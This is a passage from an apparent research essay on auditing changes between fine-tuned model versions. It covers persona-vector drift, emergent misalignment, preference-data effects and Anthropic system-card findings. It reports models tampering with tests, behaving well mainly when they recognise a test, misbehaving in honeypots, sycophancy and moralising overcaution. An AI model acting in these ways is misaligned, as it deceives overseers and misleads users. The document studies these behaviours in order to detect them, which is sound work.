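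The near-zero gaps at short lengths are weaker evidence than they look, because the original model probably gave so few warnings there that the style model could hardly give fewer. Han also notes that the experiment shows that length can produce most of the gap, but does not prove that training caused the gap that way. The investment results are open to a more basic doubt, because the testing program did not check which model was answering and Han could not verify this later.

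Even if length explains nearly everything, investors who ask an ordinary question still get fewer warnings. The finding mainly affects how the company would fix this. It could ask for slightly longer answers or train the model to include the warning in a short one, and it would have no reason to suspect that the model had become indifferent to people's savings.

A change in style can also affect the measurement. When the loose program found a warning in an answer, the strict program also found one 68% of the time for the original model, 44% for the style model and 99% for the warning-trained model. An auditor with only one program would not know how much of a difference between models came from the program's search patterns.

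### Checking that both models can do the task

Before treating an answer as a choice, an auditor should check that the model could have answered differently. KoBBQ allows this check because each type of ambiguous question has a counterpart in which the text supports an answer. The original model got 88.2% of these counterparts right, and Han's trained models scored between 86.2% and 89.8%. The trained models could still read the passages about as well as before, so a general loss of comprehension does not explain why some of them answered more of the ambiguous questions.

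The company could do the same with refusals. It could ask both versions, in a separate conversation, whether each borderline request might be dangerous, then compare refusals only on the requests that both classify correctly. Both versions are then compared on the same requests, unlike in the comparison of stereotyped shares. The result doesn't cover any other requests, including those that the new version has just learned to recognise.

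Sometimes the design of the test can cancel out incompetence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured sycophancy with multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. A model that is bad at arithmetic will often pick a wrong answer, and sometimes it will be the suggested one. So they asked each question twice, with two different wrong suggestions:

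influence of the hint = chance of answering W when the hint is W − chance of answering W when the hint is another wrong answer

If the model picks W because it can't multiply, it will do so equally often under both hints, and the difference will be zero.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers, and the share of training hints that were right was varied. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed nearly every wrong hint in the test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints in training, the influence of the test hints stayed near zero. The reward had no term for agreeing with the hint, so this change was unintended, but it is harder to tell whether it is a change in values.

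### Scoring the same words with both models

Length, formatting and answer rate all cause trouble because each model chooses what to write. An auditor can instead fix a pair of answers in advance, one harmful and one harmless, and compare the probabilities that each model assigns to them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this score for an answer of n tokens:

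score = (1/n) × the sum of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

preference = score of the harmful answer − score of the harmless answer

shift = preference of the new model − preference of the old model

Dividing by n keeps a long answer from scoring badly just because it has more tokens. A positive shift means fine-tuning made the harmful answer more likely relative to the harmless one.

They applied it to three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that were emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On 50 pairs of answers, the average shifts were 0.448, 0.470 and 0.412, and at least 49 of the 50 pairs had a positive shift for each model. A shift of 0.448 multiplies the harmful answer's typical probability per token by about 1.6, relative to the harmless answer's. On ten further pairs, the average shifts were smaller (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), and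 nine of the ten pairs had a positive shift for each model.

When the same models wrote their own answers to 168 other prompts, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were both harmful and coherent. Both measures show that all three models changed for the worse, but one can't replace the other. On nine test prompts, the models' average preferences between the harmful and harmless answers were almost neutral, at −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022, yet the models wrote harmful answers to the same prompts 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of the time. The measures can differ because a fixed pair covers only two of the many answers a model could give.

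The medical model, one of the models under test, wrote both answers in each pair. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that this may favour its way of writing. If its harmful answers were blunter than its harmless ones, a model that had learned to be blunt would show a positive shift even if it were no more inclined to cause harm.

The brevity company could guard against this by writing four answers to each request: a short refusal, a long refusal, a short helpful answer and a long helpful answer. Suppose the scores change as follows between the old and new versions.

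| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Helpful answer | +0.32 | −0.08 |

The average change for short answers is 0.40 higher than for long ones, which is the intended change in style. The average for refusals is only 0.02 lower than for helpful answers, so disposition shows little sign of change. If the company had compared only a long refusal with a short helpful answer, it would have found a difference of 0.42 and might have concluded that the model was no longer cautious.

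Fixed answers would also help with the Korean questions. An auditor could compare the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and its opposite on all 8,139 questions, including those where the model would normally say the answer is unknown. The auditor would then be testing both models on the same set. The result would still describe a hypothetical choice that the model would rarely make in practice.

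### Ratings that adjust for style

Developers often judge a new version by human votes. On the website LMArena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. It also publishes "style control" ratings, which adjust statistically for features such as length and formatting.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings with and without style control to compare Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further using SimPO, a form of preference training. SimPO raised the overall rating by 20 points without style control and by 15 with it. The mathematics rating rose by 10 points without style control but fell by 12 with it, and the gain in coding shrank from 19 points to 6. The mathematics results suggest that voters liked the new model's presentation more than its mathematical content.

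These differences are small. On the usual rating scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, and a 12-point deficit to winning about 48%. Boughorbel and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings.

Style control also adjusts for the length of the models' own answers, and the same kind of adjustment made the regression on investment warnings misleading. The problem is less severe here, because voters compare two answers to the same question. But a longer solution to a mathematics problem may be better because it includes a necessary step, and the adjustment would then remove part of a real improvement. An auditor who wants to know whether the model got better at mathematics can mark its final answers instead.

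Boughorbel and colleagues trained crosscoders to find out what else had changed. They found no features exclusive to either chat model when they compared the two directly, so they compared each with the pretrained base model. They then found 113 features specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version, and a language model sorted these into categories. They report that features for safety and content moderation increased by 32.8% and linguistic features by 43.8%.

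Those percentages exaggerate the evidence. The safety shares, 16.07% and 21.35%, match 18 of 112 features and 19 of 89. The linguistic shares match seven and eight features. Most of the apparent growth comes from dividing by a smaller total, just as the stereotyped share of the Korean answers rose when the model answered fewer questions. The features also came from two separately trained dictionaries, and Boughorbel and colleagues say their method can't show that the features caused the differences in performance.

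### Measuring drift along a trait direction

Another approach looks for the trait inside the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as a difference between two averages:

persona vector = average activations when showing the trait − average activations when not showing it

The researcher gets the two sets of activations by instructing the model, for example, to flatter the user in some conversations and to be frank in others. The drift between two checkpoints is then the part of the change in average activations that lies along this vector:

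drift = (new average − old average) · v / ‖v‖

where v is the persona vector. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes seven such directions from the model before fine-tuning and measures every later checkpoint along all of them. This produces a list of seven numbers that shows which traits appear to be moving.

We can expect this to work because fine-tuning may act much like steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to a model's activations. If that vector lies along an existing persona direction, the result is the same as steering the model along that direction. The paper also describes 2025 work in which persona vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

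Some results fit this account. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false statements in four domains, then used neutral questions to measure the shift along eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most, and moved further when the training data were more badly wrong. The same three traits were already visible when the original model processed the training data, so developers could check a dataset before training on it.

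But much of a shift in activations may be unrelated to the trait being trained. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model separately on 24 traits and recorded how its activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. About half of each shift lay along a single direction common to all the fine-tunes. Every pair of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that were supposed to be opposites. After the researchers removed the common direction, the shifts for these supposed opposites were still no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

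These directions came from fine-tuning rather than from instructions, so the result does not apply directly to persona vectors. But a persona vector that points along the common direction will show drift after almost any fine-tune, so the company should measure its control models along the same vectors, as Kaplan did with the power-seeking direction.

Trait directions can also rotate during training, just as feature directions can. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

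change in average trait score = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

Here s is the trait score of an answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The first term is positive when training favours answers that show the trait. The second measures how much the score of the same answer changes. This term is zero if the score depends only on the text, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever model wrote it. It may not be zero if the score comes from activations, because rotating them can change the score.

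Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem by training only the layers above the one they measured. With the other layers frozen, the first term predicted the changes in 15 SAE features with a correlation of 0.98. They concede that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. In ordinary fine-tuning, an auditor would have to extract the directions again from the new model and check that they still steer the same behaviour.

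There is little evidence yet about how stable the directions are. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they kept changing through most of pretraining and settled towards the end, which is reassuring for comparisons made afterwards. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of persona vectors would still hold after fine-tuning.

A vector may also fail to separate values from style. A model instructed to be evil may write like a film villain, and the resulting vector will partly represent that tone. Running both checkpoints on the same neutral text removes differences in what they write, but it can't remove tone from the vector. The researcher could extract the vector from pairs of answers that differ in intent but closely match in tone and length.

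### Can capability and values be separated at all?

Some changes do not seem to fit just one of these categories. Suppose a coding model has always favoured passing its tests over solving the problem, but the old version could not find a way to tamper with them. If the new version can and does, a comparison of behaviour will show a new kind of misconduct, even though the model's aim has not changed. Greater capability can also make a model look better. A new version that can detect when it is being tested may behave well in the test and no differently from before in ordinary use.

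A change in capability can be hard to separate from a change in values. Suppose successful tampering is worth 5 units to the model and every attempt subtracts 2. The old version succeeds 10% of the time, so an attempt is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and it doesn't try. The new version succeeds 60% of the time, so an attempt is worth 3 − 2 = +1, and it does try. The behavior has reversed because the success rate rose, although the model values the outcomes as it did before. The objection is that a behavioral test can't distinguish this from a change in values.

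This objection holds for any single test, but a change in ability and a change in aims lead to different predictions when an auditor varies the situation. The auditor could give the old version a working method of tampering. If it uses the method as often as the new version does, it already had the aim and lacked only the skill. If it ignores the method and solves the problem, the new version's disposition has probably changed. The auditor can also make tampering harder or riskier, or lower the reward for passing, and see when each version stops tampering.

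The same approach helps with a model that notices tests. The auditor can write each scenario in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles ordinary use. A real improvement in values should appear in both. If the model's behaviour improves only in the obvious tests, it has probably become better at recognising them.

Soubki and colleagues call following the arithmetic hints sycophancy, but the models learned to do it only when the hints were right at least half the time, which made following them a good way to earn the reward. In their example prompt, the user passes on a suggestion from "another person", so agreeing with it would hardly flatter the user. The models may therefore have learned a shortcut rather than a wish to please. An auditor could test this by attributing the same hint to the user, to a stranger or to a faulty calculator. A model that follows the hint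 in all three cases has learned to copy hints, while one that follows it only when it comes from the user is deferring to the user.

Patterns across several traits can also help answer this question. Hunter and colleagues studied 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models and found that caring about the user and agreeableness tended to rise and fall together, while punitiveness moved the other way. A broad change in values should therefore show up in several related tests. However, one language model judged all the traits, so a change in tone might have affected several scores at once. The judge also discarded answers that gave no evidence about a trait, so the scores for different models could be based on different questions.

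They also found that, across the 24 traits, the typical drift of Qwen3.5-9B under fine-tuning correlated at 0.88 with the difference between its pretrained base model and its chat version. Even after training on data meant to teach nothing in particular, the model showed somewhat less care for the user. If an auditor sees many dispositions move back towards the base model together, fine-tuning has probably worn away some of the earlier training. That is still value drift, but it doesn't suggest that the model learned a new aim from the new data.

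If a model detects that every scenario is a test, however realistic, then varying the situation only shows how the model behaves when it is being tested. More prompts won't solve this, so an auditor would need evidence from the model's internals or from its ordinary use.

The table lists the patterns that an auditor might find and the reading that each supports.

| Observed pattern | Reading it supports |
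|---|---|
| A phrase-matching program counts fewer refusals, but human readers count as many as before | Style: the model declines in different words |
| The gap nearly disappears when both models must write answers of the same length | Mostly style, unless the behaviour is too rare at that length to fall further |
| The new model refuses less, and also fails to identify the same requests as risky | Capability |
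| The new model identifies the risks as well as before, but refuses less at every assigned length | Disposition |
| The model gives more stereotyped answers because it answers more questions, and the stereotyped share is unchanged | Less caution about answering; its preferences about whom to name remain unknown |
| In both the short and the long pairs of fixed answers, the harmful one becomes more likely | Disposition, if the model's own answers also become more harmful |
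| The old model behaves the same way once it has the necessary tool or method | New capability in the service of an old aim |
| Behaviour improves only in scenarios that are obviously tests | Better recognition of tests |
| The model follows wrong hints from any source | A learned shortcut |
| The model follows wrong hints only when they come from the user | Deference to the user |
| Activations move equally far along a trait direction in the control models | Generic drift from fine-tuning |
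| Many dispositions move towards those of the pretrained base model | Partial loss of earlier training |

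## Which changes were intended?

Suppose the company has shown that the drop in refusals is real, that the short answers caused it, and that it concerns a disposition. The company still can't tell from the models whether the change was unintended.

Evidence that a change was intended has to come from outside the models, because intent depends on what people wanted before training. Suppose two companies start from the same model and run the same recipe with the same random choices on the same hardware, so they end up with identical weights. Managers at one company thought the old model refused too much, and trained for short answers partly to reduce refusals. Managers at the other only wanted brevity. The drop in refusals was intended at the first company and unintended at the second, even though tests of the weights, features or answers would give both companies the same results.

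Control fine-tunes show which changes the chosen content caused, but not which changes the developer intended. Developers often cause changes they didn't intend, even with carefully chosen data. Generic drift can also be intended. For example, a developer who knows that almost any fine-tuning makes a model refuse less might fine-tune an over-cautious model for that reason.

Ciaperoni and colleagues want every explanation of a behavioural shift to link back to the datasets, prompts and settings behind it. An auditor can use such a record to see what the developer did, but judging whether the shift was intended also requires a record of what the developer expected.

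### Four things to compare a change with

An auditor could compare a change with a list of expected changes written before training, the developer's published specification (a document describing how its models should behave), the training data, or the judgement of the people the model affects. In the brevity example, these comparisons might give the following results.

| Change | List written before training | Specification | Training answers | Users |
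|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers half as long | Wanted | Permitted | Short throughout | Most approve |
| No greetings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Almost none has a greeting | Some find the model cold |
| More arithmetic errors | Accepted, up to 1 point | Accuracy required | Working left out | Few notice |
| Fewer refusals of borderline requests | Not mentioned | Needless refusals and harmful help both discouraged | 300 risky requests answered | Those who got an answer approve |

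All four agree only about the length of the answers.

The list of intended changes is the only source that records intention directly. It needs numbers to be useful, for example that the median answer should become 40% to 60% shorter and that the refusal rate for borderline requests should stay within 3 percentage points of the old rate. An entry such as "better safety" would cover almost any result. The list also needs to be written before anyone sees the results, because someone who sees that refusals have fallen may sincerely remember having hoped for it. The company can guard against this by asking reviewers which way they would expect a behaviour to move before showing them which way it moved.

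The list should also separate changes the company wants from changes it only expects and will tolerate. The training was not meant to cause arithmetic errors, so they count as unintended even though the company should expect them.

The list's main weakness is that it is short. Thirty entries leave out nearly everything a model diff might reveal, and an omission could mean either that the company didn't care about a behaviour or that it never considered it. A sensible default is to treat any unlisted change in disposition as unintended until somebody has reviewed it, and to accept unlisted changes in style without review.

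A specification covers many more situations, and people outside the company can use it. But it describes how a model should end up, and training can bring a model closer to that by accident or take it further away on purpose. It may also be too vague to rule anything out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model and its tests, gives the aim of post-training as a "helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". Either a fall or a rise in refusals could fit that aim, by making the model more helpful or more harmless. By April 2026 the aim had become more specific. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, post-training was meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, a long public document about how the company wants the model to behave.

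Users can judge whether a change is good for them, which matters a great deal when deciding what to do about it, but they usually can't know whether it was intended. A model also affects people who don't use it. For example, a user may be delighted to get help picking a lock, but that reaction doesn't account for the lock's owner.

The training data are the reference most likely to mislead, even though they look like the most objective one because anyone with access can read them. A model can learn things from a dataset that the people who assembled it never noticed.

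### Opinions that nobody chose

*Value Drifts* gives a clear example. The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. The drift for each stance is a simple subtraction:

drift = average probability of the stance after training − average probability before

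Fine-tuning a small Llama base model on WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 38 points, almost all of it within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca instead raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

The difference comes from the datasets. Among items related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Yet developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote WildChat's answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a developer who trained on WildChat would have copied this tendency from another company's model without choosing to.

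The verdict here depends on the reference used. A list of expected changes would probably include following instructions but not immigration. The WildChat model would better fit a specification that requires even-handedness, though nobody had aimed for that result. Someone who read the Alpaca answers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, because the lean appears only when somebody sorts the answers by topic and counts.

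Preference training changed stances less, and the researchers traced this to the data too. In the two standard preference datasets they used, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and style and expressed much the same values, so they provided little signal for changing the model's stances. But after training on one of these datasets, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points under SimPO, 20 under PPO (a reinforcement learning method) and 1 under DPO. A developer who had set a tolerance of 5 points in advance would have classified the SimPO and PPO changes as unintended drift.

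The researchers then built their own preference data, with 9,453 prompts and two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supporting answers as better, the small Llama model's support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, by 15 under SimPO and not at all under PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. So a developer who had read every pair would still have needed to know the training method to predict what the model would learn.

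### Bad advice, and good advice in the wrong place

In emergent misalignment, the gap between what the data contain and what the model learns is much wider. In the original study, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans. They also trained a version on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so an auditor looking only at the code could not have predicted which model would become broadly misaligned.

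Domingues and colleagues used matched controls to show that the harmful content caused much of this kind of drift. That doesn't mean the developer intended the broad misconduct. A company that carelessly trained on flawed code would have wanted a model that coded better, and even a malicious company that wanted flawed code might not have wanted a model that praised slavery.

Removing bad examples before training, the precaution these results suggest, isn't enough, according to Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on answers that were appropriate in context, then asked the models about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong. Each training set had about 1,000 examples, and the researchers removed the few that a language model judged misaligned. The table gives the share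 of misaligned answers as a range across the four models.

| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Handling the data of an app's users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | Safety advice for people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

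This differs from emergent misalignment because the damage stayed mostly in the matching subject. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The three training sets also serve as controls for one another. The smaller Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 34.4% of the questions about equality after training on the farming examples, but to only 2.0% after training on the examples about research data, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The main exception was the smaller Llama model, which also became worse at protecting privacy after training on the accounts of dangerous acts (from 2.4% to 13.0%).

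The percentages probably overstate the risk from an ordinary fine-tune, because one language model wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples and another made them harder. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. But Bakman and colleagues also report the effect in Dolly, one of the two ordinary datasets that made Fraser and colleagues' models more harmful.

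In the privacy experiment, adding appropriate answers from the affected subject helped, but adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. To choose the appropriate answers, a developer must first know which subject is affected, and they can't learn this from the training data. Bakman and colleagues conclude that reading the data is a poor way to predict how aligned the trained model will be.

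A reviewer who checked the farming examples one by one would have been right to approve each of them. To classify the result as unintended, the developer needs a reference that covers job applicants as well as cattle, such as a specification that requires equal treatment. The developer also needs to test how the model treats job applicants, which a company that makes software for farmers might not think to do.

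### The update that users rated highly

The references conflicted in the case of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of the usual tests and of a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

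OpenAI had not set out to make the model flatter people, and its published specification already prohibited sycophancy. Going by the data, though, the flattery looked intended, since people had rewarded it with their ratings and the users in the trial seemed content. Even people who liked a flattering answer when they rated it could object to a chatbot that flattered everyone about everything.

Even if a comparison of the two versions' internals had detected the change, someone would still have had to recognise it as a fault. If the diff had shown that the new version was warmer and agreed with people more often, a team that wanted a friendlier chatbot could have seen that as a success. A written limit, such as a rule that the new version should not endorse more bad plans than the old one, would have given the team something to check the diff against.

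### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic has published checkpoint comparisons for its commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot of that model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On several tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most. One of these tests used "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. For this test, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

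The researchers then checked whether this recognition affected behaviour. On 100 honeypots, the final model said more than 80% of the time that it was probably in a test, and it never misbehaved. When they suppressed features and other directions related to being tested, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without any steering. In this test, at least, the final model behaved well partly because it treated the scenarios as artificial. In another test, about financial crimes, suppressing the same directions produced no misbehaviour.

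The stated aim of post-training doesn't settle whether the model was meant to get better at recognising tests, because a model that notices a test is not obviously less helpful, honest or harmless. Anthropic treats the change as a problem because it could lead the company to underestimate the risk in real use. The model may have learned to recognise tests from its training data, since the honeypot tests closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training.

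The Sonnet 4.5 card also contains a rare explicit statement about intention. The model expressed less emotion than other recent Claude models, and in 250,000 conversations from early testing it expressed happiness about half as often as they did. Anthropic writes that it wanted to reduce some kinds of harmful sycophancy, which can include emotional language, but that "some of this reduction was accidental". A control fine-tune without the training against sycophancy could show how much of the reduction that training caused. But determining how much of the reduction Anthropic intended would require a target written down before training, because the same examples could have removed both flattery and harmless enthusiasm.

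Bluntness may be another side effect with the same origin. When the researchers applied Goodfire's amplification method to Sonnet 4.5, the model became blunter and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering a "reality check". Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a feature for blunt speech had strengthened substantially during training, "perhaps as a byproduct of training to avoid excessive sycophancy". Bluntness is less likely to be an accident of one training run because it appeared in two models, but they were trained by different recipes, so neither is a replicate of the other.

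In the "Unsupervised model diffing" section of the Opus 4.5 card, researchers inspected the ten features that strengthened most on each test. A feature for narrative storytelling ranked second on the blackmail test, and one for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions was among those that weakened most, which an auditor could find alarming. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have regarded the scenarios as stories or role-play, but calls the significance of these trends unclear.

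Neither card reports seed replicates or control fine-tunes in its sections on these comparisons. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic did include ordinary pretraining documents, on which the features hardly changed, and generic chat questions, on which they changed a lot but mostly in response to conversation formatting. These results show that the features for fake content did not simply grow on every kind of text. They don't show whether a second run, or post-training without honeypots, would have produced the same growth. Anthropic can still say that the released model has these features, which is what it needs to decide about release. The explanation for bluntness is a causal claim, so the word "perhaps" is appropriate.

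Three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards list no section on model diffing, seed replicates or control fine-tunes in their tables of contents, but they do cover some changes during training. The card for Mythos Preview has a section on how post-training affected "transgressive actions", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one on the growth of grader awareness, the model's recognition that its work will be scored.

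These two cards also include a direct test of how well the model follows its constitution, which Anthropic introduced in the Mythos Preview card. The test gives the company a fixed reference for comparing versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the new model followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and was much less sycophantic. It was also slightly more likely to give discouraging or moralising answers, which Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, and much more likely to remark that it was being tested. Anthropic presents the discouraging tone as a drawback, and it may be another side effect of reducing flattery. An outsider still can't tell whether the company expected this change and accepted it in exchange for less flattery.

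Sonnet 5 was also the first Claude model to criticise the constitution's rule that it must obey certain absolute limits even when it considers them unethical. A test of obedience would not detect this change if the model still kept to the limits. Some people might see the criticism as an early sign that the model's values were drifting away from the rule, while others might welcome its candour. Anthropic could have settled which interpretation applied by writing down before training whether it expected the model to agree with the rule or only to follow it.
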